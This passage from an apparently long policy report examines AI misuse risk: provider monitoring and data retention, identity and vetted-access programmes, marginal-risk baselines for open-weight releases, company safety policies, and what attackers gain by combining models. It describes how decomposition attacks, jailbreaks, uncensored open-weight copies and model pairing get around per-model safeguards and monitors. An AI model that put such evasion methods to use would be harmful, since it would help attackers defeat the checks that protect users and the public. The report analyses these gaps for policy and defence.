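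OpenAI also keeps records for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can opt out. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced a system in August that looks for patterns across related requests while the customer controls the storage or the encryption keys. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a suspected problem, but its staff can't see the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this system with Anthropic's data-logging requirement.

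The following month Anthropic offered customer-controlled storage too. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says many businesses, especially in regulated industries, had struggled to use models that required retention. Under the new arrangement, alerts go to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

Alerting the customer works for a bank if someone has stolen an employee's login. The alert is useless if the customer is the attacker, so the arrangement depends on the provider choosing trustworthy customers. OpenAI's version gives OpenAI a signal it can act on, and the company reserves the right to retain flagged content from particular customers when it needs to investigate a severe risk. In either system, a pattern spread over several customers is presumably harder to find if each customer's data is stored separately.

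### Identity checks

Stored records are more useful if the provider knows which accounts belong to the same person. Brown and colleagues suggest stronger identity or payment checks to make throwaway accounts harder to get, and they point to the rules that require banks to know who their customers are.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes one such check, which the company is introducing for some uses. Users have to show a physical government ID and may have to take a selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs, photocopies or student cards, which will exclude some honest people. An outside company, Persona, holds the images. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, the system also makes a template of the user's face. Discord, a chat service, chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 but changed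 its mind after users objected.

Identity checks help against combined misuse mainly by linking one person's accounts and making bans harder to evade. They don't reveal what someone intends to do with an answer, so a fraudster with a genuine passport can pass.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* also lists privacy-protecting credentials as a possible remedy. Such a credential might let users prove that they have only one account without revealing their names. It would reveal less about them than a passport scan, but someone would still have to issue it, and anyone who couldn't get one would lose access.

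### Vetted access to sensitive abilities

Providers can also ask what users do for a living. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) loosens the hacking safeguards for security professionals, in three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
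| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Organisations | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

Most members have to accept data retention, and the safeguards may block permitted work even for approved users. Independent researchers can't get beyond the first tier, however skilled they are. A two-week wait is also too long for an organisation like Hugging Face that needs help during an attack.

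OpenAI runs a similar programme. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced its expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and warned of possible limits where OpenAI has little visibility, such as when customers use its models through another company's platform. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that asking for identification and a professional purpose is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

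These vetting programmes control requests that look sensitive, so they don't directly prevent decomposition, which relies on harmless-looking requests such as asking for a sample CV. Vetting can help indirectly, because a provider with a separate route for professionals can be stricter about borderline requests from everyone else.

Restricting access to a whole model goes further. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* reports that the company first gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that protect critical software. Outsiders couldn't send the model even harmless requests, which prevented them from combining it with other systems but also from using it for legitimate work.

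*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a compromise in which access rules depend on how capable a system is. Anyone could use deliberately limited systems anonymously. More capable systems would require registration, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable ones, with full records kept of their use. Schoolchildren could then get help with homework without showing identification, but a researcher without an institution might lose access to the best models.

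### What providers could tell one another

If someone uses closed models from two companies, each company has only part of the record. The companies could share details of suspicious accounts, but passing on whole conversations would expose private data to more people. A short warning would reveal less but give the second company less evidence to check. A mistaken warning could shut an honest person out of several services.

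OpenAI (2025) lists the Frontier Model Forum and the American and British government testing centres among its partners. This doesn't show that companies exchange information about individual accounts, and readers would need much more detail to judge whether such sharing catches people who combine models.

### The model on the attacker's own machine

Even if every closed provider shared all its data with the others, they couldn't see an open-weight model running on the attacker's computer. In the May 2026 experiment, the monitor received only the conversations with GPT-5.2. It had no access to the full task, which had gone to gpt-oss-120b, or to the step where that model combined the results. In real use, the plan and the final product could stay on the attacker's machine.

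If an attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model on a closed model's answers, the provider can at most notice someone collecting those answers. An attacker who used only GLM-5, which solved nine in ten of the May 2026 exercises by itself, would have sent OpenAI no requests to monitor.

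## Choosing what a new open-weight model is compared with

Because an open-weight release is irreversible, the developer has to judge the risk before publishing the weights. The usual measure is marginal risk, which is the risk with the release minus the risk under some baseline:

$$\text{marginal risk} = R(\text{with the release}) - R(\text{baseline})$$

$R$ is the expected harm from misuse. In the baseline, attackers have a particular set of models and tools, but not the new model. Nobody can measure $R$ directly, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such estimates complex and dependent on context, so developers usually compare test scores instead.

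In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported broad agreement that open releases should be judged by marginal risk. Marginal risk can be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends giving the increase in risk as an absolute number, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

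There is less agreement about the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes the safety policies of several AI companies. Amazon's policy gives internet search as an example of a baseline, while Microsoft's mentions the open-weight models that are already available. A new model will usually seem to add much more risk when compared with a search engine than with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

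### Six steps from a threat to an estimate

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing marginal risk, based on how computer security specialists analyse threats. For phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords, the steps would be:

1. Identify the threat, including who would send the emails, how, and with what resources.
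2. Describe the existing risk. Criminals sent phishing emails long before language models existed.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A model's emails add little if filters stop them as easily as they stop emails written by people.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond, perhaps by using the same model to build a better filter.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast the cost of running the model will fall.

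Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They then made their own preliminary assessments of two threats. They judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, where attackers and defenders already had good tools, but that the marginal risk was considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Once somebody has fine-tuned a model to make such images, people with no photo-editing skills can use it.

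Kapoor and colleagues made the judgement about software flaws in February 2024, when they knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model in this way. They also assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools. That assumption is much less safe now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained to find vulnerabilities.

The framework doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and it can't cover threats nobody has thought of. Some of its authors worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. They had an interest in a test that doesn't blame open models for existing risks, but the test counted against open models on fake images.

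### One model, six baselines

Kapoor and colleagues allow for more than one baseline, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose a new open-weight model scores 60 out of 100 on a test of some dangerous skill, after its developer has removed its refusals and given it extra training and tools. The scores in this table are invented:

| What the attacker already has | Score without the new model | Apparent increase |
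|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 50 |
| Web search | 25 | 35 |
| Existing open models, as released | 30 | 30 |
| Existing open models, with equal training and tools | 55 | 5 |
| A closed model with working safeguards | 20 | 40 |
| A closed model with its safeguards overcome | 70 | −10 |

The developer could truthfully report an increase of either 50 points or 5. The −10 in the last row doesn't mean the release would make anyone safer, because an attacker who already has a better tool can keep using it.

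### No AI, or only a search engine

Comparing a new model with having no AI at all shows what AI contributes as a whole. This helps a government plan for the total threat, but it is a poor basis for a release decision, because the result includes everything that older models could already do.

Web search is a more realistic baseline for information. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an open model may give accurate facts about dangerous germs that are also on the internet. But beginners can still struggle to find or use public facts, so researchers compare people who have AI with people who have only the web.

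Studies that use web search without AI as a baseline have to create that condition artificially, because ordinary web search now includes AI. An attacker has no reason to avoid AI in this way. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* blocked language models on the control group's laptops and network. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* required the control group to use Google's plain "Web" tab to avoid AI summaries.

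In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet. The estimated uplift is −1.4 percentage points, but the results are compatible with AI making success anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. Both studies also let people use several closed models as they liked, so neither can show what any one model added or what a new open-weight model would add.

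Amazon researchers used the same kind of baseline to test whether models help non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Experts graded the non-experts' plans without knowing who had used a model. The researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons.

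One group in the study wrote plans with a search engine on the first day and revised them with the model on the second. This design comes closer to measuring what a model adds to existing work. But no group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement may be partly due to the extra day.

### Other open-weight models

Comparing a new model with existing open-weight models shows whether it gives attackers anything they can't already download. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, made this comparison for its Inkling models. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports that the models scored in line with other open-weight models on internal safety tests. After further tests, including fine-tuning to bring out the worst the models could do, the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

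Thinking Machines says that finding a model doesn't advance the frontier is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling would be easier to misuse than other models, for example because people could customise it more easily. Two models with the same score can carry different risks if one runs on a laptop and the other needs a rack of expensive chips.

Comparing a new model with older models as their developers released them can be misleading, because some of the older models refuse to answer. For example, the released version of gpt-oss refused every question on OpenAI's long-answer test about biological threats. A new model that scored 20% on that test would seem to be 20 points better than the released version, but no better than the fine-tuned version. The comparison with the fine-tuned version is more realistic because attackers can download uncensored copies.

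Giving both models the same training and tools is fairer, but it is expensive, and a developer will probably get better results from its own model than from a rival's. Equal treatment can also hide an important change. Suppose two models have the same best score, but the old one reaches it only after a million dollars of extra training, while the new one reaches it as soon as it is downloaded. Comparing their best scores would miss that people who couldn't afford the training now have access to the skill.

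### Closed models

Testing a closed model with its safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer can already get from a provider. If the tester counts every refusal as a failure, this baseline can be far too low. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are safe, because safeguards can fail. In the study of computer-based biology tasks, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the safeguards.

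Testing a closed model without its safeguards has the opposite problem. It shows what the most successful attacker could get, but most attackers will get less, and the provider may close their accounts. The right baseline lies between the two and depends on the attacker's skill. Casper and colleagues therefore list the added risk of open-weight models relative to closed ones as an unsettled question.

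Both comparisons also assume that attackers would use the best alternative if the new model didn't exist. Williams and colleagues question this. Attackers may not know that a more dangerous model exists, or may find it hard to switch, particularly from a closed model to an open one they have to set up themselves.

### What OpenAI compared gpt-oss with

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss used several baselines, which bias the estimate of marginal risk in different directions. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training and a browser but tested three rival open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, without the extra training. They acknowledge that this underestimates the rivals. The comparison therefore overstates the marginal risk of gpt-oss.

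Giving only gpt-oss special treatment is the safer mistake for a company hoping to justify a release, because if gpt-oss was only slightly ahead with that treatment, it would probably have been level or behind under equal treatment. In another comparison, between the released gpt-oss without a browser and the released rivals, at least one rival scored about as well or better on most of the biology tests.

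To estimate what an open model could do with search, OpenAI tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial service that seemed to be based on DeepSeek R1. It is hard to tell whether this set the baseline too high or too low. Perplexity may have built a better search system than most attackers could, which would make the baseline too high and gpt-oss look less risky. But Perplexity designed its service for general research, and an attacker who trained R1 specifically for biology might have done better, which would make the baseline too low.

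To represent closed models, the gpt-oss study used a helpful-only version of o3 as an upper limit on what someone could get through jailbreaks or decomposition. This probably set the baseline too high and made gpt-oss seem to add less than it did. In tests by Brown and colleagues, neither jailbreaks nor decomposition scored much above 50% against GPT-5 on questions that a helpful-only model could answer. A better jailbreak might come closer to the upper limit.

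The comparison with o3 was also meant to support an argument about absolute risk, which doesn't depend on the choice of baseline. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below the level it calls High, at which a model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. A model weaker than o3 should therefore be below that level too, whether or not attackers can get past o3's refusals.

For hacking, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with the ordinary o3. That model refused just 0.7% of the time, so it was reasonable to leave the refusals in. But the comparison included no other open-weight models, so the study can't show whether gpt-oss added anything to what attackers could already download.

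The evidence that gpt-oss added little to existing open-weight models in biology is fairly good, because the main bias worked against that conclusion. The comparison with closed models is weaker, because it ranks gpt-oss against o3 when an attacker could have used both.

### When two models achieve more together

Let $v(S)$ be the attacker's success rate with a set of models $S$, let $B$ be the models in the baseline, and let $m$ be the new one. What the new model adds is

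$$v(B \cup \{m\}) - v(B)$$

but comparing the two scores gives

$$v(\{m\}) - v(B)$$

The second formula treats the new model as a replacement for the old ones. It is wrong whenever the attacker does better with both.

Comparing models' separate scores can greatly understate what an open-weight model adds. In Jones and colleagues' insecure-code experiment, Llama 2 70B alone succeeded on 3.3% of the tasks, Claude 3 Opus alone succeeded on none, and the two together succeeded on 42.7%. If Opus is the baseline, the separate scores suggest that Llama adds 3.3 percentage points, but using it with Opus raises the success rate by 42.7.

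The two models' contributions also depend on which one the attacker gets first:

| Order | Llama adds | Opus adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama first, then Opus | 3.3 | 39.4 | 42.7 |
| Opus first, then Llama | 42.7 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Average of the two orders | 23.0 | 19.7 | 42.7 |

The contributions in the table were calculated for this report from the success rates that Jones and colleagues published. The last row uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, which averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. The two shares always sum to the total, unlike the separate scores of 3.3 and 0.

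A bank box that needs two keys is an extreme case. The box opens only when the second key is added, so whoever brings that key seems wholly responsible. The Shapley value assigns half the responsibility to each key holder.

### What this means for a release decision

Llama 2 came out in July 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. If these had been the only two models, Llama 2 would have added 3.3 points and Opus 39.4, even though Opus nearly always refused the harmful requests. If they had come out in the opposite order, Llama 2 would have added the whole increase. Jones and colleagues likewise warn that even an aligned model could pose a large marginal risk.

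The Shapley value is a poor rule for deciding whether to release a model, though it may be a reasonable way to divide responsibility afterwards. If a regulator banned any model that contributed more than 30 points, Llama and Opus would both pass, with shares of 23.0 and 19.7, and attackers using both would get the full 42.7. A developer needs to know what its model adds to the models that people already have.

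Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for open-weight models that are well below the closed frontier, but such a model can still add a lot for an attacker who also has a closed one. Llama 2 70B was well below Claude 3 Opus, yet it added 42.7 points for an attacker who already had Opus.

However, Mistral 7B could also fill Llama's role, reaching 49.7% with Opus. An attacker who already had that pair would have gained nothing from Llama, except on any tasks that Llama could do and Mistral couldn't. This supports lighter checks on a new open-weight model when similar models without refusals are already available, as they are in late 2026. A much stronger closed model could still help attackers a lot, because they could pair it with any of these open-weight models.

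Assessing open-weight models one at a time can also hide their combined effect when one can replace another. For an attacker who already has Opus and Llama, Mistral adds only 7.0 percentage points to the success rate. Each open-weight developer could say that its own model makes little or no difference, but if neither Llama nor Mistral existed, the attacker's success rate would fall from 49.7% to zero.

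Meta's safety policy, as Williams and colleagues quote it, reserves its most serious category for cases in which a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Under a literal reading, neither Llama nor Mistral would meet that test here, because an attacker could use the other. If Llama and Opus were the only models, both would meet it.

Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's owner can say the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable. Similarly, a developer should ask both what its own model adds and what a group of similar models adds together.

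The 42.7 points come from success rates on test tasks, so they don't measure harm. But the same problem arises with any measure of risk if attackers can combine models. Testers can address it by running the new model alone, the baseline alone and the two together. The gpt-oss study didn't run the two together.

### What a baseline statement should disclose

Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open-weight models with existing tools and closed models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers who do make a comparison say whether the baseline includes modern AI. Readers need more detail than that to judge the result.

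A statement comparing a new open-weight model with other models should give the date of the comparison and the exact models used, including whether they were uncensored. The date matters because new models can come out while a study is under way. During the gpt-oss study, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's part of the testing.

It should also list the tools. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly because what a system can do depends on its prompts and the tools connected to it. The list should also include the scaffold's settings, since they affected the Japanese institute's scores for GLM-5.3 so much.

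A comparison of a new open-weight model with a baseline should report how many attempts each had, how much training each received and how much was spent on each.

Testers should define the attacker's skill in a way that another tester could apply. Gupta and colleagues set limits for each field. In biology, participants had passed at least one relevant college course but hadn't finished a degree in the subject. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and attackers with resources comparable to a model developer's. The baseline should include uncensored copies even for ordinary users, because they can download them ready-made.

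For a hacking test, the whole statement could be as short as this: "On 1 December 2026, the attacker has an uncensored copy of GLM-5.3, an ordinary GPT-6.2 Astra account, a web browser and a standard agent scaffold. The attacker can install software but can't fine-tune a model. We allowed ten attempts per task and spent $5,000 testing the baseline, then another $5,000 testing it with the new model added." Another tester could then vary one item, such as the scaffold, and see how much the estimate changes.

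## When each release raises the baseline for the next

Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, attackers have it too, so the next developer can count it as part of the baseline. A 2025 ICML workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describes two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline stays fixed at a time before modern AI systems, such as 2023, although millions of people were already using ChatGPT by then. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises whenever somebody releases a more dangerous one.

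The paper reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which baseline they used. Readers need this information because the same release can pass against one baseline and fail against the other.

### Five releases of four points

Suppose we could measure the total risk of misuse in points, starting from zero in 2023, and that developers may publish any model that adds no more than 5 points. Five developers then release models one after another. The numbers are invented:

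| Release | Added to the models already available | Added since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 4 | 20 |

All five releases pass when the baseline moves up with each one, even though total risk has risen by 20 points, four times the limit. Only the first release passes if the baseline stays fixed.

If each release may add at most $\ell$ points, then $n$ releases can add $n\ell$ points in total, and the rule doesn't limit $n$. A developer could also evade the rule by splitting a large jump into two releases. A model that adds 8 points would fail, but a half-trained version that adds 4 would pass, and so would the finished model that adds the other 4.

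The fixed baseline has a different problem, which is that it can forbid a release that adds nothing to what attackers can do. Suppose a sixth developer wants to release a model that is no more dangerous than the fifth. The total measured from 2023 is still 20 points, so the rule forbids the release, even though the total will be 20 whether or not the sixth model comes out.

In a 2025 report on safety policies, the Frontier Model Forum calls the gradual rise "risk creep" and warns that small increases can add up to significant growth in risk. It also objects to fixed baselines, because they could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others use weaker safeguards, and because they ignore changes in the world unrelated to AI. The Forum doesn't choose between fixed and moving baselines. Its members include the companies whose policies use moving baselines, so its warning about those baselines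 goes somewhat against their interests.

### What company policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety policies for their most advanced models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly. This table summarises those six, using a newer text for Anthropic:

| Company | How other developers' models can affect its decisions | Version |
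|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It may argue that its own models add little to a high total risk | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | It may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | It may protect a model's weights less if similar public models have weaker security | September 2025 |
| Meta | A model is in the most serious category only if a catastrophe would not occur without it | February 2025 |
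| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models | February 2025 |
| Amazon | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools | February 2025 |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the most detailed conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a competitor has released such a model, judge that adjusting its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it was new.

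The last condition is weak if the competitor's model is open-weight. Anyone can remove the refusals from a downloaded model, so almost any filter on a closed model would be more protective. The main limit therefore has to come from the condition that overall risk must not rise.

The clause may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was on the way. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* rated the Astra model Critical for hacking and said that it needed stronger safeguards. Astra was the first model to get that rating.

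Anthropic's policy has changed more. In 2023, Anthropic measured risk against a baseline that left out other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. Under its policy from October 2024 onward, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

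Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that Anthropic can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It no longer includes the clause about lowering required safeguards or the detailed list of safeguards that the clause applied to. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July text as current on December 2.

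Under the new policy, Anthropic has to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on a marginal-risk argument, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. When the total risk is high, the report also has to compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors and describe what the company did to encourage regulation.

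Anthropic's policy uses both a fixed baseline and a changing one. A footnote to its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons sets the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Competitors' newer models can't change that threshold, but they can affect what Anthropic decides to do after a model crosses it.

Competitors' precautions can also raise Anthropic's standards. If every competitor with a model that could automate AI research can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay its own models until it does.

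Anthropic's claim that its previous policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same" isn't quite right, given the clause added in 2024. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, the research centre where Williams and colleagues work, raises the concern that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, though, it favours honesty about constraints over promises that a company won't keep.

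### The case for a moving baseline

If an equally dangerous model is already free to download, withholding another may protect nobody. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that one company can publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

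The best reply is that two models with the same score are rarely interchangeable. Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers would always switch to the best alternative. They also point out, citing experiments by Jones and colleagues, that an attacker may gain from using both models.

For example, suppose two open-weight models each solve 60% of a set of harmful tasks. If they solve the same tasks, the second model adds nothing. If their successes are independent, an attacker who tries both will solve

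$$1 - (1 - 0.6)^2 = 0.84$$

or 84% of the tasks. The second release adds 24 percentage points even though its score is the same as the first. Real models probably fall somewhere in between, because they tend to find the same tasks difficult.

A developer who counts existing models when estimating the risk of a release should also count them when estimating its benefits. Supporters of a moving baseline also argue that withholding a model deprives defenders of it, and Hugging Face was able to use GLM-5.2 during an attack because Z.ai had published the weights. But if an equally capable model is already freely available, defenders can download it as easily as attackers can.

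Even then, the second release may help defenders more than attackers. A bank or a government office might refuse to run a Chinese model but accept an equally capable American one, whereas a criminal is unlikely to care where a model comes from.

### The case against it

Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. Each developer is responsible for its own contribution, however many others contribute. A company that recognised a risk, took precautions and then weakened them to match a competitor could also face legal consequences, because it would struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

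The best reply is that being responsible for a disaster is different from being able to prevent it. In the asbestos example, only precautions at nearly all the mines would have saved the worker. This is a good argument for rules that bind every developer, but a weaker one for a single developer withholding a model that others already offer.

A moving baseline also gives developers worse incentives. The least careful company can lower the standard for everyone, and its competitors have a commercial reason to follow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies might also include in the baseline models they expect competitors to release. Each could then behave recklessly because it expected the others to, even before any of them had released a model.

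*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that competition can also raise standards. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that other companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is the company's own account of its influence, and Amodei agrees that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". Recruiting pressure also can't influence a developer that doesn't compete for the same recruits.

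Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. This shows that competition doesn't always lead companies to release their models, but it is a weak test of the moving baseline. If the new models are well ahead of anything the public can use, they would add a lot of risk whether the baseline is fixed or moving.

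The third objection is that companies may misjudge whether two models are equivalent. A company has to determine how capable a competitor's model is, how well that model's safeguards work, and how much relaxing its own safeguards would raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues note that Anthropic couldn't say for certain in May 2025 whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a danger threshold. Judging a competitor's model is presumably harder.

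With several companies making the judgement, one mistake is enough. Suppose six companies each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous release would add nothing. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is

$$1 - 0.9^6 = 0.47$$

or nearly half. The figures are invented, and companies that rely on the same tests would tend to make the same mistakes, which would lower the chance that any one of them is wrong.

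This objection is much stronger for closed models than for open-weight ones. A company that compares its own model with GLM-5.3 can test an uncensored copy of GLM-5.3 on its own computers. It can still misjudge that copy's capabilities, as the Japanese institute did until it repaired its scaffold.

### After GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 made the choice of baseline a practical question in the second half of 2026. Suppose a developer wanted to publish another open-weight model with the same hacking ability a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. The new model would add little to the risk of hacking measured against a moving baseline, which would already include GLM-5.3, but a great deal measured against a 2023 baseline, as GLM-5.3 did.

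For hacking alone, the moving baseline is more useful for judging that second release, provided the developer has checked whether attackers gain from using both models. But the comparison doesn't cover biology, where the new model might be far ahead of GLM-5.3, so developers need a separate baseline for each field.

The choice of baseline matters even more for GLM-5.3. It scored close to Anthropic's Mythos in attack tests, so it would seem to add little if the baseline included Mythos. But ordinary attackers couldn't use Mythos. A post-AI baseline should include only the models that attackers can get, and by that standard GLM-5.3 added a lot.

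How much harm followed is disputed. In early autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made people fear Mythos, but that there was little public sign of change more than a month after its weights came out. Lambert wrote that if Mythos had become open-weight in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden jump in risk.

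A rush of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, including flaws in the programming language PHP and the code-hosting service GitLab. People called it "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisited the argument on October 30. Lambert largely stood by it, though nervously, and admitted to not being a security expert. Lambert also conceded that "fine" should have been defined more carefully, because the software industry was being forced into an expensive change in how it works.

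Lambert still thought some warnings about Mythos were exaggerated, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement that it would be "an actual disaster" in criminal hands. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" seemed more reasonable to Lambert, but only companies that run large digital products seemed to have experienced it so far. To show that a flaw doesn't lead straight to harm, Lambert cited a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

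October's events don't settle the matter. The Next Web reported that researchers had used OpenAI and Google models in the audits that found the PHP flaws, so those disclosures aren't evidence of harm from open weights. But a month or two without a visible disaster is weak evidence of safety, because victims may take months to discover a break-in or may never announce it.

Another problem with the comparison to April is that defenders had a head start before September. Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7 and gave selected defenders access, so they had months to find and fix flaws before GLM-5.3's weights came out. The events of September therefore show what can happen when a model like this becomes public after defenders have had time to prepare. If Mythos had been open-weight in April, attackers would have had it at the same time as the defenders.

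Lambert and the critics may also disagree more about how much harm is acceptable than about the facts. Lambert expected open-weight models to speed up a rise in attacks that was already under way. In the invented example, each of the five releases adds 4 points, which is a modest change on its own but comes to 20 points in total.

### Reporting both baselines

Developers could report both figures. For the fifth release in the example, the developer would write that the model adds 4 points to what attackers can already get, and that the total has risen by 20 points since 2023. The first figure helps the developer decide about this release, while the second helps governments, hospitals and software companies decide how much to spend on defence.

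*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks only that developers state which baseline they used and be more open about what drives the risk. Anthropic's policy comes closer to reporting both, since it requires an assessment of absolute risk alongside any argument about marginal risk. But the policy applies only to Anthropic, and most of the open-weight models in question come from other developers.

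The fixed figure will also get harder to estimate, because fewer people work without AI and defences change as well as attacks. If software companies fix most of the flaws that an AI model could exploit, the model becomes less dangerous than it was on release. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for this by counting improvements in defence but leaving out other companies' language models, which seems a sensible way to keep a fixed baseline up to date.

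Reporting the total doesn't limit it. Suppose a regulator capped the total at 10 points and kept the limit of 5 per release. The first two releases would bring the total to 8, and the third would fail because it would bring the total to 12. Developers could still release a later model that added nothing. This avoids the worst result of each baseline, but the first two developers would use up most of the allowance, and someone other than the developers would have to track the total.

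The Frontier Model Forum suggests a voluntary alternative, in which developers promise standards at least as strict as the current norm and share enough information for others to check. This would help against a single careless company, but if the norm became less strict, developers could lower their standards and still keep the promise.

Finally, the workshop paper recommends that developers prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. With closed models, companies could do this by tightening safeguards or withdrawing a model. They can't withdraw an open-weight model, so most of the reduction would have to come from better defences, such as faster software repairs, which take time to build.

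## What tests of one model can and cannot establish

Whichever baseline a developer chooses, nearly all the scores it compares come from tests of one model at a time. A developer that uses those scores to approve releases is inferring that a model is safe to release because it is safe by itself.

An attacker can get capability from one model and compliance from another, as the pairing of Llama 2 70B with Claude 3 Opus showed. Jones and colleagues explain that testing each model alone looks sound because the most capable models refuse harmful requests and the models that comply are too weak to do complicated harm.

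Medicine has the same problem. Two drugs can each pass their trials and still be dangerous together, so pharmacists check prescriptions for interactions as well as doses.

### A failed test tells you more than a passed one

An attacker with several models can always ignore all but one of them. If $v(S)$ is the best success rate an attacker can reach with a set of models $S$, then for any model $m$ in the set

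$$v(\{m\}) \le v(S)$$

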